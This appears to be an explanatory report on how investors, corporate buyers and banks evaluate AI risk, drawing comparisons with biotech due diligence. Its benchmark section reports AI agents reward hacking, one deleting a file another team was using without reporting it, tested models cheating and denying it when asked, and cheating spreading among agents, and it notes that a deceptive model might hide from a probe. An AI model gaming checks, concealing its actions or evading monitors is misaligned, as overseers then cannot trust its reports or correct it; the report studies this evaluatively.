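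Anthropic warns that any "single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic incident. *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'* (Zeballos-Roig, 2026) also quotes the company's statement that its current policies "may not provide sufficient coverage". *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) notes that the company also disclosed promises to compensate others with no upper limit and the rising cost of insuring directors and officers.

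Shareholders bear much of the loss that insurance does not cover, so they have a stronger reason than most insurers to want evidence about rare, catastrophic defects. But they can lose no more than they invested. A disaster ten times larger than one that bankrupts the company costs them no additional money. Investors therefore have a reason to pay for evidence about defects that could ruin the developer, but much less reason to find out whether those defects would also devastate everyone else.

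Anthropic amended the filing a week later. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company added a warning that it might soon reach a threshold in its own safety policy for AI that dramatically speeds up research progress. The warning drew on internal estimates and expectations for future models. So a company can quickly give investors fairly technical safety information when its lawyers think investors should have it.

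### What commentators found missing

Readers disagreed about how candid Anthropic had been. Nolan called the risk disclosures perhaps the wildest ever from a company seeking to go public. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, complained that the company mentioned existential risk only briefly, treated alignment problems mostly as prosaic and downplayed the danger "quite a lot". Both can be right, because a filing can be more alarming than other prospectuses but milder than what Anthropic's own staff say. Nolan notes that Amodei has put the chance of AI destroying humanity at between 10 and 25 per cent. An investor can't do much with a warning that something "could" happen without some idea of how likely it is.

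In *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) objects that Anthropic counted the costs to shareholders but neglected the harms to others. By Chakravorti's reading, the filing mentions overreliance on AI once and never mentions the loss of human skills. Chakravorti proposes a separate "Public Risk Statement" that would include who checks the AI's work and whether they have the time and authority to overrule it. The proposal draws on Chakravorti's own register of AI harms, but the point about checking also applies to investors, because a customer who has to hire people to catch an agent's mistakes will pay less for the agent.

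Some financial commentary left out model safety almost entirely. Kedrosky (2026), in *Post-Noise Notes on the Anthropic S-1*, listed five things that investors had missed or mispriced, under headings about interest income, growth, shareholder control and the company's future business. None was about model safety, though one heading, "Shareholders Supply Capital, Not Control", bears on safety evidence. The founders' special share carries 50.1 per cent of the votes on most matters, so outside shareholders who wanted an independent inspection of a model could not force one by voting.

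The offering raised a record $81.3 billion in November, and the shares rose on their first day, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The warnings clearly did not keep investors away, but the share price does not show whether they judged the risks acceptable, assumed that any disaster would hurt their other investments just as badly, or had not read those 94 pages.

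OpenAI would be the obvious comparison. Mowshowitz, in *AI #172*, listed OpenAI's filing to go public among the week's news, but a company can start that process with a confidential draft. In Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (10 September 2026), journalists were still guessing how both companies' lawyers would word the risk of ending civilisation. An investor comparing the two developers then would have had to use their technical publications, which follow no common format.

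### When a safety claim becomes fraud

A company that sells shares in the United States, publicly or privately, may not misstate a material fact to investors, or omit one if the omission makes its other statements misleading. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. Under Rule 10b-5, the SEC's main anti-fraud rule, investors who sue must show that the company acted knowingly or recklessly. Buyers in a public offering can also sue the company over a false registration statement under section 11 of the Securities Act, without proving intent.

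The SEC has already applied anti-fraud rules to exaggerated claims about AI, a practice often called AI-washing. Its early cases include the following.

| Date | Company | What the SEC alleged | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Delphia, an investment adviser | Claimed to use clients' data in AI-driven investing, but did not have the capability it described | $225,000 penalty |
| March 2024 | Global Predictions, an investment adviser | Falsely called itself the first regulated AI financial adviser | $175,000 penalty |
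| October 2024 | Rimar Capital, a trading business | Misled investors about its use of AI in trading | $310,000 in penalties, including those on two individuals |
| January 2025 | Presto Automation, a restaurant technology company | Overstated how far its AI could take drive-through orders without human help | Order to stop violations, with no penalty |
| April 2025 | Nate, a shopping app | Its founder raised over $42 million by claiming that AI completed purchases that contract workers handled manually | SEC charged the founder with fraud; prosecutors filed criminal charges |

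The advisers made their claims to clients, while Presto and Nate made theirs to people who might buy their shares. All five cases concerned fairly plain facts, such as whether people were typing in the orders, which investigators could check in the company's records.

Suppose an AI developer tells investors, "we verified the model's internals". Parts of this claim are matters of fact, such as whether the developer examined the model it is selling or an earlier version, whether it ran the tests it describes, and whether it reported the bad results. "Verified" also suggests a completed check with a standard for passing. If the researchers had only searched one sparse autoencoder for features related to deception, the claim could well mislead investors even though the research took place.

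Sincere overconfidence is harder to punish than deliberate deception. In *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015), the US Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion in a registration statement is not untrue merely because it turns out to be wrong. The opinion can still mislead if the company omits facts about its basis that conflict with what a reasonable investor would assume. A developer that sincerely wrote "we believe our model does not deceive users" would probably not be committing fraud if it turned out to be wrong. It would be in a much weaker position if it cited its interpretability research as the basis for this belief but omitted that the method had missed most of the deceptive models in the developer's own trials.

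The penalties in the table are tiny compared with the sums AI developers raise. Shareholder lawsuits are the larger threat. Under section 11, buyers may be able to recover the fall in the value of their shares, up to the offering price. In an offering the size of Anthropic's, even a moderate fall after a safety claim is exposed as false could lead shareholders to seek billions of dollars in damages.

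Liability for statements in a prospectus makes it safer for a company to warn investors than to reassure them. A company that lists many risks gains some protection if one of them occurs, while a company that cites a clean interpretability result makes a claim that plaintiffs could later challenge. An outside expert who agrees to be named in the prospectus as certifying the result may also take on liability. Investors are therefore unlikely to find interpretability results used as evidence of lower risk in a prospectus, even if the methods become much better.

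In 2021 a federal appeals court let shareholders pursue a case against Alphabet, Google's parent company, over allegations that it had warned that security flaws might occur when it already knew of one. By the same reasoning, a developer whose researchers had found a serious hidden defect would take a considerable legal risk by telling investors only that defects were possible. Investors may well first see interpretability findings as bad news that a company can't safely leave out.

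### Proposals for standard disclosures

Anti-fraud law constrains what companies say but does not make different companies' safety claims comparable. In *AI Governance through Markets*, Moreira Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025) propose standard AI disclosures, including on interpretability. They argue that investors misallocate capital because they can't see how a company's AI risks translate into financial risks. With common disclosures, a safer company could in principle raise money more cheaply or get better insurance terms. They describe investors' due diligence, insurance, auditing and procurement as four routes for governing AI through markets, but do not think markets alone would protect the public.

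The argument is sound as far as it goes, but the interpretability part would be difficult to write. Accounting disclosures are useful because companies calculate revenue in roughly the same way, but two developers could both report that they had "conducted interpretability research" when one had fitted a single probe and the other had spent months tracing circuits. Reporting team size or budget would be easy to standardise, but it would measure effort rather than results. For investors to compare results, each developer would have to state at least which model it examined, what it was looking for, the method's detection rate, and what it found. If disclosure were voluntary, companies with good results would also be more likely to report, so investors would have to decide how suspicious to be of the others.

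Outside evaluators might solve part of this problem. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as a commitment to embed evaluators in the company, whatever its competitors do. They could examine things that shareholders will not see and publish a conclusion that investors could use without access to the model. The value of that conclusion would depend on what the evaluators were allowed to inspect and whether they could publish a result that Anthropic disliked.

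### Investing in interpretability companies

Investors have put substantial money into interpretability, but this doesn't show that they rely on it to judge AI risk. Goodfire, a San Francisco company that develops interpretability tools, raised $50 million in April 2025 in a round led by Menlo Ventures that included Anthropic. In February 2026 it raised another $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion.

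An investor in Goodfire is judging Goodfire's business. It may expect AI developers to pay for tools that help find errors or control training, or scientists to pay for help extracting knowledge from models of biological data. Goodfire could do very well from such customers even if no insurer or investor ever accepted its findings as evidence that a model was safe. By contrast, a fund considering a stake in a hospital software company would be using a finding to judge risk if it paid Goodfire to examine the company's diagnostic model, learned that the model relied on which scanner had produced an image, and lowered its offer or insisted on a repair before investing.

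## How companies that buy AI check it before use

A hospital considering that diagnostic model would probably send the vendor a security questionnaire long before asking what the model had learned about scanners. Corporate buyers designed most of their checks for ordinary software, where the main worries are stolen data and failed servers. These checks still matter for AI, but several of them assess the vendor more than the model.

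### From the questionnaire to the contract

Suppose a bank wants to buy an AI refund agent that a start-up built on a large developer's model. The bank's questionnaire covers where the start-up stores customer data, who can read it, which subcontractors the start-up uses, and whether anyone will train a model on the bank's records. The start-up can answer all of these questions truthfully without knowing how the model works.

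Certificates show that an outsider has checked some of the answers. For a SOC 2 report, an accountant examines a company's controls over security and, if the company chooses, related matters such as privacy. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date, while a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period of months. The accountant might check that the start-up cut off access for a sample of former employees. That makes it less likely that one of them could tamper with the agent's instructions, but the bank still doesn't know how often the agent refunds the wrong person.

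ISO 42001 is a standard for how an organisation manages AI. A certified company has to assign responsibility for its AI systems, assess their risks and effects, and correct problems. But a company could do all this and still sell a mediocre model. The newer AIUC-1 certificate does require tests of the agent itself.

The bank may first see an interpretability finding in the model report, often called a system card, that the developer publishes with a new model. These reports contain scores on capability and safety tests, and a few also describe what researchers found inside the model. They cover the foundation model as the developer tested it, before the start-up added its own instructions, payment tools and refund rules. The developer also chose which tests to run and which results to publish. The start-up might switch to a newer model after the bank has signed, so the bank should insist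 on notice of any change and then repeat its own tests.

Those tests are usually the best evidence a buyer has. The bank could give the agent 2,000 old refund requests, compare its decisions with those of experienced staff, and then run it alongside them for a month without letting it pay anyone. It could also change the customer's nationality in otherwise identical requests. This would show much of what researchers could learn by changing the model's internal representation of nationality, at far lower cost and without white-box access. The internal experiment would add most if the model inferred nationality from clues the testers had not thought to change, such as the phrasing of a complaint. Old requests also lack attempts to trick an AI, which some future customers will make.

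The contract then settles who pays when something goes wrong. Several large AI developers promise to defend business customers against claims that a model's output infringes copyright, usually on condition that the customer left the filters on and did not intend to infringe. Such a promise is weak evidence that the copyright risk is low, since a developer that expected to lose many of these cases would be reluctant to make it, but it is not evidence about other risks. Standard terms typically disclaim responsibility for accuracy and cap the seller's liability, often at about a year's fees. If the start-up charges £100,000 a year and its agent wrongly refunds £2 million over a weekend, the bank will probably bear most of the loss. A promise to repay wrong refunds would be much stronger evidence about the agent, provided the start-up had the money or insurance to honour it.

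### Why banks ask for reasons

Banks have used statistical models in lending for decades. A bad model can cost them a great deal, so they practice model risk management. Staff keep a list of the bank's models and rank them by how much harm an error could do. The developers of an important model document how they built it. Validators, who did not build the model and gain nothing from its approval, then look for faults and can recommend that the bank reject it or limit its use.

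Validators examine the model's conceptual soundness, meaning whether its design, data and assumptions make sense for its purpose. For example, a credit model might use the pattern that people who apply at three in the morning default more often. The pattern may be real, but a validator would want to know why it exists and whether it would hold if the bank changed its advertising.

Validators also carry out outcomes analysis, which compares the model's predictions with what happened. Suppose a model gave each of 10,000 borrowers a 3 per cent chance of default, so the bank expected 300 defaults but saw 420. If borrowers defaulted independently of one another, the difference in standard deviations would be

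$$
\frac{420-300}{\sqrt{10{,}000 \times 0.03 \times 0.97}} \approx 7
$$

which is far too large to be chance. But borrowers do not default independently, because a recession hurts many of them at once. The validator therefore has to work out whether the model or the economy was to blame, and for that it helps a great deal to know how the model made its predictions.

Reasons also matter more when results are slow, because a validator who cannot wait for the outcomes has to rely more on whether the model makes sense. The bank will learn within days or weeks that it refunded the wrong customer, but a mortgage may take years to go bad.

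Conceptual soundness is hard to judge in a language model. A validator can go through the twenty inputs of a credit model one by one, but nobody chose a language model's billions of weights with refunds in mind. The validator can still review the software around the model, such as the step that looks up an order before the agent decides. Interpretability could in principle help the validator assess the model itself. If researchers traced a circuit that compares the order date with the refund deadline, and showed that interfering with it changed the decision, the validator would have roughly the kind of evidence needed to judge conceptual soundness.

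### The rules in the United States and Canada

US supervisors do not currently ask for this. *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, announced new guidance on 17 April 2026, issued jointly with the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. The guidance keeps conceptual soundness and outcomes analysis but excludes generative and agentic AI, which the agencies call "novel and rapidly evolving". It therefore covers a conventional credit-scoring model but not the refund agent.

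The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and a bank will not face supervisory criticism merely for departing from it. According to a critical opinion piece in American Banker, bankers now have to sort out many questions about AI, especially agents, for themselves. In April the agencies were planning a request for information on banks' use of AI, including both kinds the guidance leaves out.

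Banks' existing habits may affect how they check AI more than the new guidance does. The guidance replaced a 2011 framework that banks and their suppliers had relied on heavily, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026). A large bank's validators may well ask their usual questions about a language model even though no supervisor tells them to. But the 2011 framework also suggested that when vendors withheld their code, banks rely more on varying the inputs and comparing the model with alternatives. This sets a precedent for accepting behavioural evidence when a bank can't see inside a model.

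Canada's Guideline E-23, from the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions, takes effect on 1 May 2027. It applies to federally regulated insurers as well as banks, and its definition of a model includes AI and machine learning, without an exclusion like the American one. Institutions will have to consider how explainable a model needs to be for its purpose, but the guideline does not require interpretability tools. A bank could meet it with good documentation, testing and limits on use.

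### The Barclays experiments

Tatsat and Shater (2025), two quantitative analysts at Barclays, tried interpretability tools on financial tasks. They believe their paper, *Beyond the Black Box*, is the first to apply mechanistic interpretability to finance. They used fairly small open models from two families, OpenAI's GPT-2 and Google's Gemma.

| Method | Task | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens, which reads off the word a model would choose at each layer (GPT-2) | Complete a sentence about a share price after good earnings | Early layers favoured "fall" and later layers "rise" |
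| Attribution patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another (GPT-2 Small) | Complete simple statements, such as what bond prices do when interest rates rise | Components in layers 8 and 10 did most to support correct answers |
| Sparse autoencoder features fed into a decision tree (Gemma) | Predict from a headline whether a share price will rise or fall | Financial terms and ticker symbols were among the most useful features |
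| Share of activity in features related to bias (Gemma) | Flag biased wording in loan files | Flagged examples scored 36 to 41 per cent, others 25 to 28 per cent |
| Share of activity in financial features (Gemma) | Decide when to look up documents before answering | After a lookup, the model gave a more detailed answer and cited an SEC rule |
| Turning up a credit-risk feature (Gemma) | Rate financial statements from very negative to very positive | Correct "very positive" ratings rose from 654 to 953 |

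The last experiment has the most substantial measurements. Besides the gain in the table, the number of neutral sentences the model mislabeled as "somewhat positive" fell from 132 to 36. A bank that sorts financial news could benefit from an improvement of that size. But Tatsat and Shater compared the adjusted model only with the unadjusted one, so it is unclear whether turning up a different feature or writing a better prompt would have worked as well. The result is stronger evidence that the adjustment helps than that the feature is correctly named "credit risk."

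The loan experiment is closest to what a validator might want, though it is a small demonstration using invented sentences. One flagged example labels a single mother with irregular income a high-risk loan. The method measures biased language in the file rather than biased decisions, so it could miss a lender who discriminates in neutral language. It would also help to know how the method scores a harmless sentence about a single mother, since a feature that responds to any mention of women would flag that too.

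I would be more sceptical of the document lookup as a guard against hallucination.

The system consults outside documents when two financial features account for less than 20 per cent of the model's feature activity. Tatsat and Shater chose this threshold for illustration. But a false statement about bond prices would presumably activate financial features about as strongly as a true one. They illustrate the method with one question about filing deadlines, which is not enough to show whether the method reduces the rate of false answers.

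All of this is research. Tatsat and Shater wrote in 2025 that such methods were "not yet widely known or implemented in real-world financial systems", and that analysing large models by hand was infeasible. The trade publication Risk.net published a later version, *Beyond the black box* (Tatsat and Shater, 2026), in September. A month later, *Ariye Shater and Hariom Tatsat on AI explainability* (Cesa and Cardona Castellanos, 2026) presented the work as a method for monitoring AI. Monitoring is closer to a validator's daily job than the earlier demonstrations, but Barclays does not appear to have announced that it uses the method on live systems. A bank that rents a closed model could not use the method without the developer's help.

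### Rakuten's filter for personal data

The Japanese technology company Rakuten has gone further and put an interpretability tool into service. The tool is meant to filter out names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses that customers sometimes type into messages to Rakuten's AI agents, before Rakuten processes the messages further. Staff of both companies describe it in Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten*. Goodfire has a commercial interest in the result.

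A second, smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, processes each message, and a probe uses the model's sparse autoencoder features to classify whether each fragment of text is personal data. To protect customers' privacy, the team trained the probe on invented messages, then tested it on real ones in English and Japanese. Probes that used sparse autoencoder features generalized better from invented to real messages than probes that used the model's activations directly. This was surprising because earlier research had mostly found no such advantage. In an interview with Latent Space, a technology podcast, Goodfire also discusses cases in which sparse autoencoders do worse.

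When the team simply asked Llama to find the personal data, it scored 51 per cent on F1, a measure that combines missed items and false alarms. The probe scored 96 per cent using the same model. Large commercial models performed about as well as the probe but cost between 10 and 500 times as much. However, a still smaller model that the team had trained specifically for the task matched the probe at marking the exact extent of each item and beat it on a looser measure, so Rakuten did not strictly need interpretability to get a good filter. Goodfire acknowledges that such a model is the better choice in some settings, but argues that probes are easier to extend to new tasks.

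### A safeguard is different from proof

Rakuten uses the probe on Llama's activations to learn about a customer's message. The probe does not test the model that runs the agent, so the filter's success does not show that this model is free of serious hidden defects.

A probe that examined the agent's own model could in principle provide strong evidence. If it caught 95 per cent of deceptive models and wrongly flagged 5 per cent of sound ones, a clean result would be 19 times as likely from a sound model as from a deceptive one (a likelihood ratio of 0.95/0.05). Those rates are hard to check because nobody has a collection of commercial models with confirmed hidden aims. Rakuten, by contrast, can label real messages and count how many phone numbers its filter misses. A deceptive model might also learn to hide from a probe, a problem that does not arise with phone numbers.

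The consequences of an error also differ. If the filter misses one address in twenty, Rakuten still leaks far fewer addresses than it would without a filter. An insurer could factor the measured miss rate into the premium, as it could for a filter that didn't use interpretability. But a wrong judgment about a foundation model would expose the insurer to accumulation risk.

### Public scores for behaviour

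Buyers can already get simpler evidence for free. In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public website with 17 benchmarks and reports on 78 models. One benchmark measures reward hacking, which means satisfying an automatic check by cheating instead of doing the task. The score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Gray Swan keeps the test items private so that developers cannot train on them.

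*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up storage space. It deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting this. A bank's refund agent could similarly close difficult complaints to meet a target. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs, Claude Opus 5.5 in 4.1 per cent, Grok 4.7 in 50.9 per cent and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 per cent. The uncertainty range for Opus 5.5 is 1.2 to 7.8 per cent, so small differences between the models that cheat least mean little, but the difference between 4 and 50 per cent is large enough to affect a purchase.

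No model is best at everything. The tracker also measures how well agents resist prompt injection, and Google's newest models did very well. *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), InternetUA's Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch article, puts the chance that at least one of 15 different attacks succeeds at 2.3 per cent for Gemini 4 Argon, 64.7 per cent for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 94.3 per cent for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. The last two have open weights, so a bank that wants interpretability evidence may find that the models it can freely inspect are also much easier to attack. For a refund agent that reads messages from strangers, resistance to attack should probably come first.

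Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself but also sells private evaluations to AI developers. Its co-founder Zico Kolter joined OpenAI's board in 2024, which buyers should know when OpenAI's models rank first for reward hacking. Publishing results for each model and scenario helps outsiders look for unusual results, although they cannot rerun tests whose items are private.

Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that five leading models all cheated when the UK's AI Security Institute tested them on cybersecurity tasks in July 2026. Most would not admit it when asked, so a buyer should check an agent's logs instead of relying on its account of what it did.

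An agent that scores low for cheating when tested alone may cheat more in a group. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually did so after seeing a teammate cheat. Of those that saw a cheat accepted, 94 per cent also cheated, and 34 per cent still did so after an AI reviewer had rejected the teammate's cheat. In networks of 256 agents, 44 per cent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, against 2 per cent of the others. A bank that plans to run many refund agents with a shared record of past cases should therefore test them together, and include a few bad decisions in the record to see whether the agents copy them.

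## What biotech investors learned about evidence of mechanism

Biotech investors have to commit money years before anyone knows whether a drug helps patients, whereas a bank can watch a refund agent for a month before letting it pay anyone. Nor can investors judge a molecule by looking at it. The American biotech industry's trade body, BIO (2021), put the average time from the start of human trials to approval at 10.5 years, and the likelihood that a drug entering those trials would be approved at 7.9 per cent.

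In the meantime, investors rely partly on evidence of mechanism, meaning an explanation of what the drug acts on in the body (its target) and why that should change the disease. Interpretability researchers offer similar explanations of AI models, and biotech investors have had decades to learn how often such explanations prove correct.

Phase I trials mainly test whether a drug is safe, phase II trials look for signs that it works, and phase III trials test this in many more patients. About half of drug failures come from a lack of efficacy and about a quarter from a lack of safety, according to *Translating genome-wide association studies at multiple scales* (2026). A drug can act on its target exactly as intended and still fail because the target matters less to the disease than the drug's designers thought.

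### What investors check

Due diligence usually starts in the data room, which for a drug company holds laboratory records, trial reports, patents and letters from regulators. AlbionVC, a venture firm, advises founders to tailor the data room to the questions investors ask. The advice is sensible, but it means the company selects much of the evidence.

Investors therefore look for signs of selection. *Biotech Due Diligence Risk Checks*, a guide from the advisory firm Phoenix Strategy Group, treats a mid-study change of endpoint (the result a trial sets out to measure) as one of the clearest warnings. The company may have noticed that the original measurement was going badly. Letters from regulators can also reveal unresolved safety concerns that the company left out of its pitch deck.

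Patents matter even if the science is perfect. A patent typically lasts 20 years from filing, and a decade of trials uses up half of that. Investors also check whether the company owns the discovery or licenses it from a university, and whether a rival's patent could block sales.

Few investment firms employ experts in every relevant field, so most hire advisers. Alacrita, a consultancy that has carried out more than 375 due diligence assignments, argues that academic experts may know the science well but lack industry experience. Alacrita has a commercial interest in this argument because it sells the alternative, but its advice to assess different areas together is sound. For example, nine years of remaining patent life may be long enough, unless the regulatory adviser concludes that the company needs another four-year trial.

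Investors can also pay an independent laboratory to repeat the company's key experiment. They often invest in stages, making each further payment only after the company reaches an agreed milestone. An investor might first fund the repeat experiment, and fund a phase I trial only if the experiment succeeds.

### How evidence enters the price

The simplest valuation multiplies what a drug would be worth if approved by its chance of approval. A drug that would be worth $1 billion, with an 8 per cent chance, is worth

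$$
0.08 \times \$1{,}000\text{ million} = \$80\text{ million}
$$

before costs. The investor also has to allow for the wait. At a discount rate of 10 per cent a year, $80 million in 10.5 years is worth about $29 million today.

The 8 per cent is itself a product of the chances of passing each stage. Suppose they are 50 per cent for phase I, 32 per cent for phase II and 50 per cent for phase III and approval together, and the three stages cost $2 million, $10 million and $50 million. An investor who stops at the first failure should expect to spend

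$$
2 + (0.5 \times 10) + (0.5 \times 0.32 \times 50) = \$15\text{ million}
$$

instead of the full $62 million. Releasing money in stages is valuable because most drugs fail before the expensive trial.

In this example, evidence that raises the chance of approval by one percentage point adds $10 million to the value before costs and discounting. Investors can buy estimates of that chance. Chancellor (2024), in a white paper for the data company Citeline, introduced a tool that produces them and marketed it as an aid to investment decisions. Investors can include evidence of mechanism in the same calculation only if someone knows how much it should change the probability.

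### What genetic evidence is worth

Researchers have estimated this for one kind of evidence, called genetic support. For example, some people are born with a gene variant that makes a protein less active. If these people also get less heart disease, a drug that blocks the protein may well protect others.

Minikel, Painter and colleagues (2024), in *Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success*, measured how much this support helps. They compared 29,476 pairs of a drug target and a disease, drawn from Citeline's commercial database of drug programmes, with 81,939 known links between genes and human traits. They counted a pair as supported if the target's gene was linked to the same disease or a very similar one. About 7 per cent of pairs were supported.

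They then compared success rates. If *N* programmes enter trials and *X* of them lead to an approved drug, the relative success is

$$
\text{relative success} = \frac{X_{\text{supported}} / N_{\text{supported}}}{X_{\text{unsupported}} / N_{\text{unsupported}}}
$$

The result was 2.6. It rose to 3.7 for evidence from a catalogue of single-gene diseases, where researchers are usually surer which gene is responsible. The size of a gene's effect on the disease made no detectable difference, so having the right cause mattered more than having a large effect. One of the paper's four authors works at Deerfield Management, a healthcare investment firm, so investors are evidently interested in this question.

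It is tempting to multiply the 8 per cent in the example by 2.6 and value a supported drug at $208 million. But the 8 per cent is an average that already includes supported drugs. If they make up 6.9 per cent of programmes, as they did among those that had reached trials, the chance *p* for an unsupported drug comes from

$$
0.931\,p + 0.069 \times 2.6\,p = 0.08, \qquad p \approx 0.072
$$

A supported drug then has about an 18.7 per cent chance of success and is worth $187 million before costs, while an unsupported one is worth $72 million. That is still a very large difference for one piece of evidence, though about four in five supported drugs would fail.

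The multiplier also depends on the data. Kostiuk, Igumnov and colleagues (2026), in *ct-validation*, reproduced the overall result almost exactly using the same drug programmes. When they used a much broader collection of public trial records and public genetic data, the multiplier fell to 1.52, which would make the supported drug in the example worth about $117 million. They attribute the fall mainly to the broader and less precise list of diseases in the trial records. An investor who quotes "2.6 times" should know which programmes the figure is based on.

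Kostiuk and colleagues also split the advantage by stage. Supported drugs were 1.08 times as likely to pass phase I, 1.59 times as likely to pass phase II and 1.26 times as likely to get from phase III to approval. (These multiply to about 2.2, which differs from the overall figure because that figure leaves out more unfinished programmes.) An investor who invests after a successful phase II trial should use only the 1.26, since the trial has already tested much of what the genetic evidence predicted. Similarly, an interpretability finding would probably add less to the assessment of a model with a long record of use than to the assessment of a new model.

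Most of the genetic support in the study was discovered only after the drug programme had begun. *Mendelian randomization as a tool to inform drug development using human genetics* notes that earlier studies of this kind were also retrospective, so it remained unclear how much investors would gain by choosing drugs with genetic support. A genetic link also does not make a gene a good target. Of 645 genes that recent studies had newly linked to type 2 diabetes, Minikel and colleagues found that only two were targets of approved diabetes drugs.

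More elaborate evidence of mechanism is not necessarily better. Genetic studies often identify a stretch of DNA containing several genes, and researchers have to work out which one matters. They can choose the gene nearest to the variant that affects the disease, or they can look for a gene whose activity appears to change with that variant, which gives a more satisfying causal story.

*Benchmarking genome-wide association study causal gene prioritization for drug discovery* (Ji, Kerrebijn and colleagues, 2026) tested both methods on 992 pairs of targets and diseases with known outcomes. The odds of approval were 3.76 times as high for targets chosen by the nearest-gene rule as for other targets. For the more elaborate method, the odds ratio was 0.90, with a margin of error that included no effect. Of the 34 targets that only the elaborate method selected, one led to an approved drug. Companies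 may have favoured nearby genes, which would make the nearest-gene rule look better than it is, although Ji and colleagues tried to correct for this. An insurer shown a detailed circuit diagram could reasonably ask for the same kind of comparison, to see whether the diagram predicts failures better than a simple probe or a behavioural test.

Evidence of mechanism can also help predict harm. In *Human genetic evidence enriched for side effects of approved drugs*, Minikel and Nelson (2025) found that a side effect was twice as likely when genetic evidence linked the drug's target to a similar trait. This use would be more familiar to insurers than to investors because it concerns what could go wrong.

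### Why investors repeat experiments

A multiplier is useful only if the finding behind it is real. *Academic bias & biotech failures* (2011), a LifeSciVC post by an investor at the venture firm Atlas, describes a start-up that spent about $5 million trying to build on an academic laboratory's discovery, but no one could reproduce the original results elsewhere. The laboratory's notebooks showed that its researchers had systematically ignored negative data. According to the post, a rule of thumb among investors is that industrial laboratories will fail to repeat at least half of the studies in even the best journals.

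Begley and Ellis (2012), in *Raise standards for preclinical cancer research*, reported that scientists at the drug company Amgen had tried to confirm the findings of 53 landmark cancer papers and succeeded with six. When an attempt failed, the scientists tried to contact the original authors, exchange materials and repeat the work under their direction. Some of the unconfirmed papers had already led to hundreds of further publications, and even to trials in patients, without anyone checking the basic claim. Begley and Ellis also cite Bayer, which had reported similar problems in 2011.

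The Amgen scientists had deliberately chosen surprising papers, so their figure doesn't apply to biology as a whole. Neither company revealed much about the failed studies, which made the results hard to check. Two later projects were more open. *Investigating the replicability of preclinical cancer biology* (Errington, Mathur and colleagues, 2021) reports on repeated experiments from prominent cancer papers. The Brazilian Reproducibility Initiative organised 56 laboratories to repeat more ordinary work, described in *Estimating the replicability of Brazilian biomedical science* (2026).

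| Project | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bayer, 2011 | Published preclinical studies, 70 per cent of them on cancer | About 25 per cent held up well enough for the project to continue |
| Amgen, 2012 | 53 landmark cancer papers | 6 confirmed (11 per cent) |
| Errington and colleagues, 2021 | 50 experiments from 23 cancer papers | 46 per cent of the effects tested on several criteria replicated; the median positive effect was 85 per cent smaller |
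| Brazilian Reproducibility Initiative, 2026 | 45 experiments using common laboratory methods | 20 to 44 per cent replicated, depending on the criterion; the median effect was 58 per cent smaller |

Effects that shrink when a study is repeated matter to investors as much as failed replications. A drug that reduces tumours by half in the original paper and by 8 per cent in the repeat still has an effect, but patients and hospitals may not want it.

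Errington and colleagues completed only 50 of their 193 planned experiments, partly because original papers left out essential details and some authors did not share data or materials. They caution that a failed replication does not prove the original wrong, since the second laboratory may have made a mistake or the effect may occur only under narrower conditions. Kane and Kimmelman (2021), in *Is preclinical research in cancer biology reproducible enough?*, compare early cancer research to a diagnostic machine that selects ideas for clinical trials. The replication projects suggest that it lets through many false findings, but they provide much less evidence about how many real ones it rejects. In the terms used for AI models, an investor would need both the detection rate and the false alarm rate.

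Begley and Ellis found that in reproducible studies, the researchers had been careful about control experiments, the quality of their materials and their own bias, and had described all their data. In many of the studies that could not be reproduced, the researchers analysing the results knew which samples had received the treatment, or presented a single experiment that suited their hypothesis. An investor can ask about each of these practices before paying for any laboratory work.

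Bermingham (2017), in *Caveat Subscriptor When Academia Touts A Breakthrough*, describes why the repeat should be independent. He helped start a company based on a widely publicised paper. Its investors funded the academics to continue their research and, at the same time, contract laboratories to try to repeat the original result. For more than a year the academics kept producing data that supported their claim, but the contract laboratories could not confirm it. The investors closed the company, and a pharmaceutical company then published its own refutation. Bermingham believes the academics were sincere, so better questions about their honesty would not have helped.

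Many investors still skip this step. Fight Aging!'s *Why Don't Biotech Investors Run Replication Studies Before Investing?* (2024) quotes a biotech founder who is surprised that venture firms will write a $5 million cheque but won't pay for a $10,000 experiment. The site warns that the founder may be biased, but the arithmetic supports the founder's view. If half of such findings are false and the experiment catches only half of those, it saves an average of $1.25 million per investment. The case for repeating the experiment is weaker when it takes a year, as Bermingham's did, and a rival investor is ready to sign now.

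Investors in Theranos, a blood-testing company, skipped much simpler checks. The company raised more than $700 million on the claim that its own device could run a wide range of tests on a few drops of blood, but it ran most of them on other manufacturers' machines. Its founder, Elizabeth Holmes, sent investors reports carrying the logo of the drug company Pfizer, which had not endorsed the technology. Calling Pfizer or comparing Theranos's results with an ordinary laboratory's on the same blood samples could have exposed the problem. A jury convicted Holmes of defrauding investors in 2022.

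### When the measurement improves and patients die

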